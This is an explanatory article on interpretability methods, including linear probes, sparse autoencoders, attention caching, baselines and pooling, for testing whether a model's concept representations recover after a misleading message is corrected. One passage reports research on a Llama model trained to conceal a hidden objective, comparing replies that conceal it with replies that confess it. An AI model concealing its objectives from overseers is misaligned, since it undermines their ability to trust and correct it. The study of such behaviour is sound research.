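# Do Language Models' Internal Concept Representations Recover After Misleading Context?

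## How a model represents a concept while it reads a conversation

A language model produces each answer from the whole conversation so far, including false or one-sided messages that someone has since corrected. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, can track how a model represents a concept from one message to the next. They mainly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which turn the model's internal numbers into a reading for a single concept. If a misleading message shifts the reading, researchers can test whether a correction brings it back.

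In a short example conversation about a battery coating, the first message gives verified results: 48 of 50 coated cells passed an endurance test, and an outside laboratory repeated the test and got the same figure. Then a colleague writes that two cells failed and that the coating is worthless. The third message is a correction stating that a faulty charger caused both failures and that the colleague's remark should be disregarded. Finally, the user asks whether the coating is reliable.

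Suppose that a pattern inside the model tracks "this finding has good support", and that it was strong during the first message and weak during the second. After the correction, the colleague's words are still in the conversation, and so are the vectors that the model computed while processing them. The pattern may still be weak when the model processes the final question, and the answer may be too pessimistic, but neither is certain. Evidence about the stored vectors, the pattern's strength at the final question, or the answer can be poor evidence about the other two. The reason has to do with where a model keeps information.

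### Tokens, layers and attention

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in large models. Each layer of the model takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

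A layer has two parts. The feedforward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, spell out how it does so for a single token. An attention head (a layer has many, side by side) computes a query vector from the stream at position $i$. It also has a key vector and a value vector for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $A_{ij}$ that the head gives to that position, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position $i$:

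$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer, $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, and $W_O$ maps the weighted sum back into the stream. The condition $j \le i$ means that a token can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. In the battery conversation, the word "reliable" in the last question can therefore draw on all three earlier messages.

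Elhage and colleagues also point out that information added to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. But it persists this way only from layer to layer at one token position, and only attention can carry it to the next message.

### Concepts as directions, and how to read them

Most work on this subject assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the concept is more strongly present at a position when the vector there extends further along that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the popularity of this assumption in machine learning to a formulation from 2022. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes several claims that the word "linear" covers: a simple classifier can read the concept off the vector, adding or subtracting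 the direction can steer the model's output, and the whole vector is a sum of such directions. The first claim can be true without the second, because a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses.

A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ fitted to labelled examples. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built theirs from yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They appended "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, took the residual stream at that answer token, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was factual. They held out a tenth of the questions for testing. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents the true one and the false one, whichever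 it would have chosen. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) skips the fitting, using the average displacement over fifty labelled examples as the direction and a single dot product as the reading.

A probe finds only the concept that its maker labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It answers a difficulty that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe: many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models pack more concepts into a vector than it has entries. The SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give its two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

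$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder gives each dictionary entry, or feature, a non-negative number called its activation. Most activations are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) by its activation and adds up the results. In the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained on the residual streams of Google's Gemma 3 models, $\sigma$ keeps a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. Their dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million features, and they aimed for between 10 and 150 active at a time.

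In a toy example, the activation vector is $x = (5, 4)$, the dictionary has three features, and both offsets are zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Encoder result for (5, 4) | Activation (threshold 1) | Direction in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The decoder returns $2 \times (1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$, so the SAE has split the vector into two features with nothing left over. Suppose the vector at a later position is $(3.5, 4)$. Feature B again gets 5. The encoder result for A is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so A's activation is zero. The decoder returns $(3, 4)$, leaving out $(0.5, 0)$, so a feature's activation can be zero even when the vector contains a small amount of that feature's direction.

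Nothing in the training ties a feature to a human concept. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues call dictionary entries "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that people hope to find. According to Shu and colleagues, a common way to label a feature is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. The label may not fit in a very different context, and the same concern applies to probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), an instruction to judge correctness was enough to change the direction that a truth probe learned.

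### A later message cannot change an earlier state

Both instruments read one vector, at one layer and one token position. The position matters because, in models that process text from left to right, a new message does not change the activations at any earlier position.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves by induction over layers that text appended to a sequence cannot change the model's vectors at earlier positions. The starting vector at a position depends only on the token and its place in the sequence, so appended text cannot alter it. Each layer computes its output at position $i$ only from its inputs at positions up to $i$. If those inputs are unchanged, the output is unchanged too, so the result holds for every layer. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested a version of this by changing one field in a prompt and comparing the keys and values before that field. The difference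 was exactly 0.0.

Ordinary software depends on this property. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, explains that programs store the keys and values of past tokens at each layer in a key-value cache and reuse them for each new token. This reuse would fail in a model whose attention runs in both directions. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) notes that in such a model, each new token changes the keys and values everywhere.

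The model's weights do not change during a conversation either. So when somebody reports that a feature "went dark" after the colleague's remark, they can only mean that its activation is zero at later positions. If the feature had an activation of 5 at the word "passed" in the first message, it still has that activation there after the remark and the correction. The correction can change only the activations at the positions that follow it.

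The earlier states also remain available to attention, with exceptions that depend on the model's design. In some models, certain layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the software may drop older entries for those layers. Other models combine attention with layers that keep one running summary of the text and update it with each new token. Those layers cannot retrieve the state of a particular earlier token. In long conversations, therefore, only the full-attention layers in these models can still access all the earlier states.

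### What the stored states hold

A model can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so a low reading for a concept at the latest token does not necessarily mean the model has lost it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They ran the model on pairs of stories and, one layer at a time, replaced the vector at the last token before the answer in one run with the vector from the other. Swaps in layers 34 to 52 transferred a pointer to where the answer lies in the story. Swaps transferred the drink itself only beyond layer 56. Until then, the drink's name was stored at its own token, earlier in the text. A reading for "coffee" at the last token in layer 40 would probably have been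 low, even though the model answered correctly.

Stored states can also hold conclusions. Li gave models a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a status field, let them process the whole prompt, then replaced the stored keys and values of the field alone, so that "pending" became "shipped". Without a written chain of reasoning, the models still decided as if the order were pending. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the decision from a fresh run, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028. Recomputing everything after the field gave a score of 1.0. The models had already made the decision and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks. Transplanting the eight most influential positions moved the decision by 0.74 to 0.79, while transplanting eight random positions moved it by at most 0.035.

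A contaminating message can therefore leave traces beyond its own words. In the battery conversation, if the model replied to the colleague before the correction came, its internal states at the tokens of that reply may encode a judgment about the coating. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured such traces in 600 histories in which a later record replaces an earlier one. For example, one history first names Mike Mignola as the creator of the comic character Abe Sapien, then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. When they hid the old record from attention but kept the states of later tokens as first computed, accuracy on questions about the earlier situation barely changed. Recomputing those states with the old record hidden lowered that accuracy by about 20 to 41 percentage points, so the later states had kept information from the old record. In two of three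 models, this information had also interfered with answers about the current situation, and recomputing improved their accuracy, from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B.

These experiments altered the cache directly, mostly using constructed prompts in which a fact is replaced. They show where old information can be stored. Neither Li nor Zhou and colleagues took a reading for a concept before and after a misleading message, so their results don't show whether such a reading recovers.

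In Li's work, appending a plain correction to the end of the prompt brought the probability of the right decision close to 1.0, even though every stored verdict stayed in place. A more forceful wording, which told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate, brought the probability to only 0.81.

### Four things that may persist

| What may persist | Can a correction change it? | How researchers examine it |
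|---|---|---|
| The text in the context | No; only deleting or rewriting the history does | They read the prompt |
| The stored states at earlier positions | No | They hide, recompute or swap them |
| The reading at a new position | Yes | They apply a probe or an SAE there |
| The answer | Yes | They score the generated text or the probabilities of fixed options |

The first two always persist when text is only added to a conversation, so finding them after a correction is not evidence of failed recovery. The last two are more interesting to measure, and they can give different results. A reading can stay low even though attention retrieves the information needed for the answer. It can also return to its old level in a direction that has little influence on the answer.

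Studies need to define what counts as the answer, because measuring only which value a model prefers can miss failures in what it writes. Zhou and colleagues gave models a record of a 12-hour duration, then a later record that changed the number to 18 and referred back to the first for the unit. Hiding the old record made all eight models favour the new value more strongly over the old one, but six of them then gave fewer complete answers, some because they left out the unit and others because they failed to stop.

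### Contamination and correction

A contaminating message is an earlier false, one-sided or role-setting message that may shift how the model represents a concept. In an example from *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user insists that toads are not frogs after the model has correctly answered that they are. The message may also come from the model. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes "context pollution", in which the assistant's early misreading of a task stays in the conversation and biases its answers after the user has clarified what they want.

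A contaminating message doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation unless software carries the text or the cache into another one. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does change the weights and so affects every conversation. The same is true of training on leaked test questions, which is also commonly called "contamination" in machine learning.

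A correction is a later message that retracts, contradicts or questions the contaminating one. It adds text and removes none, so Shnaidman treats retracting a message and deleting the history as different operations. Retracting a claim also differs from asserting its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) illustrates this with a selection task in which candidate B has both priority and the highest score. When the user withdraws the priority, B should still win on its score. A model that drops B has reacted to the retraction without reconsidering the remaining evidence.

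The same distinction affects what counts as a recovered reading. In the battery conversation, the correction doesn't change the verified results, so the reading from before the colleague's remark is a reasonable baseline. If the third message had instead withdrawn the outside laboratory's confirmation, the reading should not return fully to that baseline.

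## Measuring loss and recovery against a baseline

Testing for recovery requires measuring the representation of the same concept at least three times: before the misleading message, after it, and after the correction. These measurements are comparable only if little else changes between them. In a conversation, however, the text grows longer, the topic changes, and the first measurement may come from a statement while the last comes from a question.

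### The steps

The researcher first chooses a concept narrow enough to label. "This finding has good support" would work for the battery conversation, but "reliability" would be too broad because it also covers reliable people and chargers.

Next, the researcher chooses the features, or fits the probe, on texts that are not used in the later test. In a dictionary of a million features, some will fall by chance after the colleague's remark, so a researcher who picks features because they fell will find a loss whether or not the remark caused one. The choice of other settings can bias results in a similar way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed their directions on one part of the data, chose the best one for steering a model on a second part, and checked its advantage on a third. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of combining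 readings from many tokens. She picked the layer at which the simplest method, plain averaging, worked best, so that the choice of layer did not favour the method that eventually won.

The third step is to fix the token positions. A new message cannot change the states at earlier tokens, so every later reading has to come from new tokens, which should be the same words each time. The yes/no questions that Lampinen and colleagues used meet this condition because the reading always falls on the answer token. In the battery conversation, a researcher could copy the conversation at each stage and append "Is the coating reliable?" to the copy, so that no test question becomes part of a later test. However, Lampinen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that asking the question itself shifts the representation.

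The researcher takes a baseline reading after the verified results, a second reading after adding the colleague's remark, and a third after adding the correction, then compares the three.

### Retention and recovery

Let $b$ be the baseline, $c$ the contaminated reading and $a$ the reading after the correction. Two ratios summarise them:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a}{b} \qquad\qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{a-c}{b-c}$$

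In a hypothetical case with $b = 4.0$, $c = 1.0$ and $a = 1.6$, retention is $1.6/4.0$, or 40%, and recovery is $0.6/3.0$, or 20%. Recovery is lower because it excludes the quarter of the baseline reading that remained before the correction. A recovery above 100% means that the reading ended above the baseline, and a negative recovery means that the reading fell further after the correction.

Retention makes sense only if zero means the concept is absent. Suppose a different instrument adds 2 to every reading, giving 6.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Recovery is still 20%, because the added 2 cancels in both differences, but retention rises from 40% to 60%. A probe's score includes an offset that depends on how researchers fitted the probe, so its zero is partly a convention. Scores can also be negative. Lampinen and colleagues subtract the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one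 and add up the differences over all questions. This margin is negative when the probe rates the false answers higher overall. If a margin goes from 4 to −2 and returns to −0.5, recovery is 25%, but retention is −12.5%, which makes no sense as a share.

One remedy is to subtract a reference level before dividing. Sadeghi and Becker do this when measuring how well a probe from one model works in another. Their measure is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they subtract 0.5 from both numbers. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 then counts as 50% retention, where the raw ratio would be 78%. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) take a similar ratio for single features, after subtracting each feature's average reading over all tokens.

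Recovery is unreliable when the loss is small, because it is calculated by dividing by the loss. If the reading fell only from 2.0 to 1.9 and then rose to 2.1, recovery would be 200%, though all three numbers may differ only by noise. One such conversation can distort an average. Averaging it with the first case (20%) gives a mean recovery of 110%. Dividing the total rise across both conversations by the total fall gives $0.8/3.1$, or 26%, which is a much fairer summary. When the loss is negligible, recovery can't be measured.

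The baseline also has to be reliable. Lampinen and colleagues wanted to use a second model, Qwen3 14B, to repeat their experiment on a conversation about machine consciousness. With no conversation before the test questions, the model got 52.2% of them right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They left it out of this test because they had no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

### Which baseline

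Suppose the researcher in the hypothetical case took the baseline of 4.0 at the last word of the verified results, and the other two readings at the final question. The fall from 4.0 to 1.6 then combines the effect of the misleading message with that of reading at a question, where the pattern might be weaker anyway. Two further runs can separate these effects. Both start with the same verified results but replace the colleague's remark and the correction with neutral messages of the same length, say about the delivery date of the cells. The first run ends after these messages, and the second continues to the final question.

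| Baseline | Text up to the reading | Reading | Corrected reading (1.6) as a share of it | What may explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before contamination | Verified results | 4.0 | 40% | Everything added since |
| Neutral conversation of equal length | Verified results, neutral messages | 3.5 | 46% | The question, the remark and the correction |
| Matched control | Verified results, neutral messages, final question | 1.7 | 94% | The remark and the correction |

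The question accounts for 1.8 of the total fall of 2.4, the neutral messages for 0.5, and the remark and correction together for only 0.1. A researcher who had only the first baseline would have reported a lasting loss of 60%, but the loss measured against the matched control is 6%.

The matched control also changes the estimate of recovery, from 20% to 86%. Without the correction, the reading at the question was 1.0, compared with 1.7 in the control. The correction raised it to 1.6, recovering $0.6/0.7$, or 86%, of the loss caused by the remark. Strictly, the contaminated run should also have a neutral message in place of the correction, so that it has as many messages as the runs it is compared with.

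The other two baselines are still useful. Comparing with the reading before contamination shows how strong the pattern is now relative to the start, whatever the cause. The neutral conversation shows whether the pattern fades as other text accumulates, but it also moves the reading to a different word, which may account for part of the 0.5. Running several sets of neutral messages helps, because each set will have some effect of its own.

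The choice of neutral text depends on what the researcher wants to hold constant. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes an experiment in which models read explanatory documents before answering, with lorem ipsum (meaningless filler text) of the same length as the control. This filler controls for length but not for the presence of a sensible conversation, and a model may process a question differently after a page of nonsense. An ordinary exchange about something else is a closer match for a colleague's remark. For seven of her concepts, such as hedging, Agarwal uses a more closely matched control. She rewrites a passage to remove the words that carry the concept, and requires the two versions to be within 25 tokens of each other so that they can't be told apart by length.

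Even with a matched control, a contaminating message might disrupt the probe's readings in general, not just for this concept. Lampinen and colleagues check for this by asking general science questions after the same conversation as the questions on its topic. If the probe still separates true from false answers to the science questions, a change on the topic questions is more likely to be specific to the topic.

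### Four kinds of reading

So far $a$, $b$ and $c$ could be any number that an instrument returns. Researchers mainly use four:

- the number of active features, either in the whole dictionary or among those chosen for the concept
- the activation of one feature
- the projection of the vector on that feature's direction, which Luo and colleagues compute as the dot product $d \cdot x$ of the vector $x$ with the feature's decoder direction $d$, scaled to length one
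- the score of a linear probe

They can give very different results for the same pair of vectors. In the toy dictionary described earlier, the vector was $(5, 4)$ at one position and $(3.5, 4)$ at a later one. The table adds a probe with weights $(1, -0.25)$ and no offset.

| Reading | First position | Later position | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Activation of feature A | 2 | 0 | 0% |
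| Encoder result for A, before the threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Projection on A's direction | 5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Probe score | 4 | 2.5 | 63% |

These numbers are all correct. The projection falls least because it includes contributions from other features. Feature B's direction partly overlaps with A's, so B adds 3 to the projection at both positions, while A's own contribution falls from 2 to 0.5. A projection can therefore stay high when the feature itself is nearly gone, or fall because an overlapping feature has weakened.

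A probe score is also a dot product with a direction, but the direction comes from labelled examples. As Sadeghi and Becker explain, the direction that best separates two classes usually differs from the one that joins their averages. It tilts away from directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, and it may rely on variation that only correlates with the concept. A later message might change that variation without changing the concept.

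The number of active features is the least informative measure of any particular concept. In the TopK SAEs that McDougall and colleagues describe, this number cannot change, because the SAE keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature can drop out because others have grown, even if its own value is the same as before. In SAEs with thresholds, the number varies from token to token, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, but many things affect it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment that added random noise just before the threshold during training. At the two highest noise levels, the SAE had 122 and 203 active features instead of the intended 256, because the noise pushed values below the threshold. The number of active features can therefore fall because of noise,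 even when no concept has been lost.

Measurements of single features and of the full set of activations can also give different results. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models as they were repeatedly trained on their own output, which, unlike a conversation, changes the weights. In the Pythia models, task-relevant information remained accessible in the full set of activations but became less concentrated in individual features. Measuring one feature would have shown a loss that a probe on the full set would not.

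### What the threshold does to a small change

In the table, feature A retains 25% before the threshold is applied and 0% after. This gap comes from JumpReLU, a rule that keeps any number above the threshold and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which proposed SAEs with this rule, explains that the threshold separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. This helps the SAE rebuild the vector from few features, but it makes gradual changes harder to follow because the output jumps at the threshold.

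An SAE's output can exaggerate both the loss and the recovery of a feature whose encoder result is close to its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and the misleading message lowers the encoder result from 2.1 to 1.9, a fall of about 10%. The SAE's output falls from 2.1 to zero, so retention is 0%. If the correction then raises the encoder result to 2.05, recovery is 98% ($2.05/2.1$) measured by the output and 75% ($0.15/0.2$) measured by the encoder result.

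The threshold can also hide a large change. If the encoder result falls from 1.9 to 0.3, the output is zero both times. The problem is larger for some features than others, because each has its own threshold and some are usually far above it when active. Averaging over many conversations reduces the jump but does not remove it. If half the conversations end at 1.9 and half at 2.1, the average output is 1.05, which is far from both encoder results.

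The SAE already computes an encoder result before applying the threshold, so a researcher can avoid most of this by saving that result and reporting it next to the activation. If the encoder result changes little while the activation drops to zero, the feature has fallen below its threshold and little else has changed. But below the threshold, the encoder result may include interference from other features, which the threshold is meant to filter out, so a value of 0.3 is weak evidence that any of the concept remains.

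### Which tokens to include

Each of the thousands of tokens in a conversation gives its own reading, and pooling combines these readings into one number. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the three common methods. Last-token pooling uses only the final position, which can draw on everything before it. Mean pooling averages over all positions, which dilutes a signal present at only a few. Max pooling takes the highest value, so it picks up brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers.

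Pooling over the whole conversation is a poor way to measure recovery, whether one takes the maximum or the mean. Earlier readings are fixed, so adding a message can never lower the maximum, and retention is always at least 100%. The mean falls when the added text doesn't activate the feature, even if that text is merely unrelated rather than misleading. For example, if a feature averages 5.0 over the 20 tokens of the first message and is zero over the next 180, the mean drops to 0.5, a retention of 10%.

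Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show how bad dilution can get in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99.13% of those in very long prompts filled with computer code. A second linear probe, which takes the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.73% of the requests in long prompts. But it also raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts, up from 0.5%, because a maximum over more tokens has more chances to be high by accident.

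The same thing can happen in a much shorter text. An independent researcher compared 3,573 pairs of replies from a dataset about a hidden objective. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The researcher ran the replies through a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to conceal such an objective, averaged the vectors at layer 50 over the tokens of the reply, and passed the average through an SAE. After correcting for the number of features tested, the researcher counted 43 features that differed between concealment and confession, but the difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation.

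The likely reason is that the two conversations in a pair share their prompt, so its tokens add the same amount to both averages and shrink the difference between them. The comparison covers one model and one layer, and the figure of 43 is doubtful because one of the features listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, above the stated limit of $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Still, the contrast between the two ways of pooling is a good reason to read only the tokens where the effect should appear. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b*, for example, records vectors only at the model's response tokens in an experiment on whether a model can hold a concept in mind while writing an unrelated sentence.

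With an SAE, the order of averaging and thresholding also matters. Suppose four tokens have encoder results of 6, 0, 0 and 0, and the threshold is 2. Applying the threshold to each token and then averaging gives 1.5. Averaging first gives an output of zero, because the average of 1.5 is below the threshold. The concealment comparison averaged first, which may have reduced a diluted signal to zero. A linear probe has no threshold and gives the same result in either order. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token in a fixed set and then averages, which also makes it possible to see where in the text the scores are high. McDougall and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as those marking the start and end of a text, when they compute averages for their SAEs.

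The choice of pooling method matters less among passages of similar length. Agarwal tested 17 concepts in three models, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. On her measure, where guessing gives 0.5, the best pooling method averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. The gap was wider for moderately difficult concepts, between 0.042 and 0.113. No method is best in every case. Sadeghi and Becker found the last token better than the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token was best for environmental topics and the maximum was best for social and governance topics.

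The choice of tokens to measure can also change the apparent effect. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that tell a model to suppress a concept with prompts in which the concept is absent, and tested at which layers a probe could still detect it. At the last token, the concept stood out briefly in the early layers and then faded. Averaged over all tokens, it stayed elevated through nearly the whole model. The average includes the words that name the concept, so it may partly reflect their presence in the prompt, whereas the last token is closer to the model's state when it starts to answer. A contaminating message and its correction usually name the concept too, so an average that includes their tokens could show a strong "recovery" just because the correction repeats the right words. Asking the same final question in every run and measuring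 at the same tokens within it avoids this problem.

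## How long features last in ordinary text

In the hypothetical battery readings, neutral messages alone lowered the pattern from 4.0 to 3.5. Drops like this happen in any text, because many features respond to particular words and fade after those words have passed. Two groups of researchers measured this normal fading in 2026 and got very different results. One counted how many tokens in a row a feature stays active, and the other tracked the projection on the feature's direction.

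### Most activations last a token or two

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how long features stay active in five language models. They defined a run as an unbroken series of tokens on which a feature's activation is above zero. At each layer, they measured the 1,000 features active on the most tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run lasted 1.1 tokens at the first layer and up to 1.8 tokens at deeper layers.

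Chance would produce runs almost as long. A feature active on a random fraction $f$ of tokens has an average run of $1/(1-f)$ tokens. These features were active on 3% to 7% of tokens on average, which gives runs of about 1.03 to 1.08 tokens. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, the runs averaged 1.1 to 1.3 tokens. Runs in the deeper layers are therefore longer than chance would produce, but still very short. It is normal for a feature to be active at "passed" in the battery conversation and zero three words later.

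Some breaks may only be brief dips below the SAE's cutoff. For a typical feature, 5% to 11% of runs are followed by a single inactive token before the feature becomes active again. Ignoring these one-token gaps lengthened the average run by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer. Runs also grew longer with depth in every model, mostly over the first half of the layers, so run lengths from different layers are not comparable.

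The same experiments suggest that a feature's direction can remain after its activation ends, though how much remains depends on the model. For the longest runs, the researchers removed the direction from the earlier tokens and measured how much less similar those tokens became to the last token of the run. The similarity fell by 12% to 13% in Pythia-160M and by 3% to 4% in Gemma 2 2B. When they instead compared the earlier tokens with the token just after the run, where the activation is zero, removing the direction still lowered the similarity by about 8% in Pythia-160M, but by only about 0.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

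### The direction fades more slowly

Luo and colleagues followed the projection $p_j^{(t)}$ of the residual stream at token $t$ on the direction of feature $j$. They took all tokens where the feature is active, moved $\tau$ tokens further on, and computed how much of the raised projection was left:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}$$

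Here $f_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation, and $\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]$ is its average projection over all tokens. $R_j$ is 1 if the projection is still as high as when the feature was active, and 0 if it is back at its average. For example, if the average is 1, the projection at active tokens is 5, and the projection 16 tokens later is 3, then $R_j(16) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$.

They computed this empirical persistence in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using two kinds of standard SAE, on documents from the Pile, a large collection of English text. For comparison, they built shuffled documents by joining sentences from different sources. Each sentence makes sense on its own, but the topic changes from one sentence to the next.

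In the natural documents, persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In the shuffled ones, it fell to about zero well before that. The decay roughly followed a power law, $\tau^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones. With these exponents, persistence after 64 tokens is about 26% of its one-token value in natural text and 2% to 3% in shuffled text.

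The difference may arise because the model carries the topic forward, or because later words bring it up again, since a document about cosmology keeps using words from cosmology. $R_j(\tau)$ includes both effects. A test of recovery therefore depends heavily on the neutral messages in its control run. If they change the subject to a delivery date, they will cause something like the fast decay seen in the shuffled documents. A colleague's remark that the coating is worthless stays on the subject, so it should cause less fading, at least in features for batteries and coatings. Compared with that control, the remark could look harmless or even helpful.

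Luo and colleagues also tested whether a feature's past activation has information that a standard SAE misses at the current token. They kept the SAE fixed and added the activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to its output, with one fitted weight per feature. On new documents, this removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the error in Pythia-160M at a distance of one token, and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. At 16 tokens, the gain in Gemma was only about 0.02%. Activations from shuffled documents gave no gain, so the effect is real but tiny. The SAE's encoding of the current token already contains most of what this simple correction could add.

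Both groups left out rare features. Luo and colleagues required at least 256 activations in their sample, because averages over fewer are unstable. A feature for something as narrow as "this finding has good support" might be too rare to include, and it could fade quite differently in ordinary text than more common features do.

### A memory for each feature

In the Persistent SAE that Luo and colleagues propose, every feature also has a state $h$, which combines its previous state with its activation $a$ at the current token:

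$$h^{(t)} = \lambda\, h^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\, a^{(t)}$$

The decoder rebuilds the residual stream from the states. Training sets a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. A feature's $\lambda$ rises if keeping its earlier activations helps to rebuild later vectors; otherwise $\lambda$ falls, and the state stays close to the current activation.

When no new activation comes in, the state shrinks to $\lambda$ times its previous value at each token, so it halves after $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ tokens.

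| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 50 tokens | Left after 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.8 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.5% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 61% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 95% | 70% |

Most of the learned $\lambda$ values are low. In Pythia-160M the median is about 0.13, and 95% of features are below about 0.44, so nearly all of them lose more than half of their state within one token. Features in larger models decay slightly more slowly. In Pythia-12B the 95th percentile is 0.62, which gives a half-life of about 1.5 tokens. The paper also describes some slow features in Gemma-2-2B, including one for cosmology terms with a $\lambda$ of 0.918 and a half-life of about 8 tokens.

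"Fast" and "slow" are therefore relative terms. Out of 16,384 features, Luo and colleagues call the 164 with the highest $\lambda$ slow and the 8,192 with the lowest fast, and leave the rest unlabelled. The fast examples respond to fixed strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "function" in computer code. The slow ones respond to subjects such as ethnic discrimination or population studies of cancer. Faster features also tend to be active on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions, so a reading at the word "coating" could pick up different features from one at the full stop after it.

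Training used sequences of 256 tokens, and every state started at zero. A state with a half-life of 693 tokens would still have 77% of its value at the end of such a sequence, so training gives little evidence about whether the model keeps anything that long. In a separate test with Pythia-160M, increasing the sequence length from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median learned value only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15. That is somewhat reassuring, but long conversations run to many thousands of tokens, well beyond the lengths tested.

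### Subjects and long contexts

To see what the slow states contain, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions in five subjects, including astronomy and business ethics, and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token. Guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe using the slowest 0.5% of the Persistent SAE's features (about 82) scored 0.79, while one using the same number of features picked at random scored 0.54. With a standard SAE, the probe needed all 16,384 features to reach 0.79.

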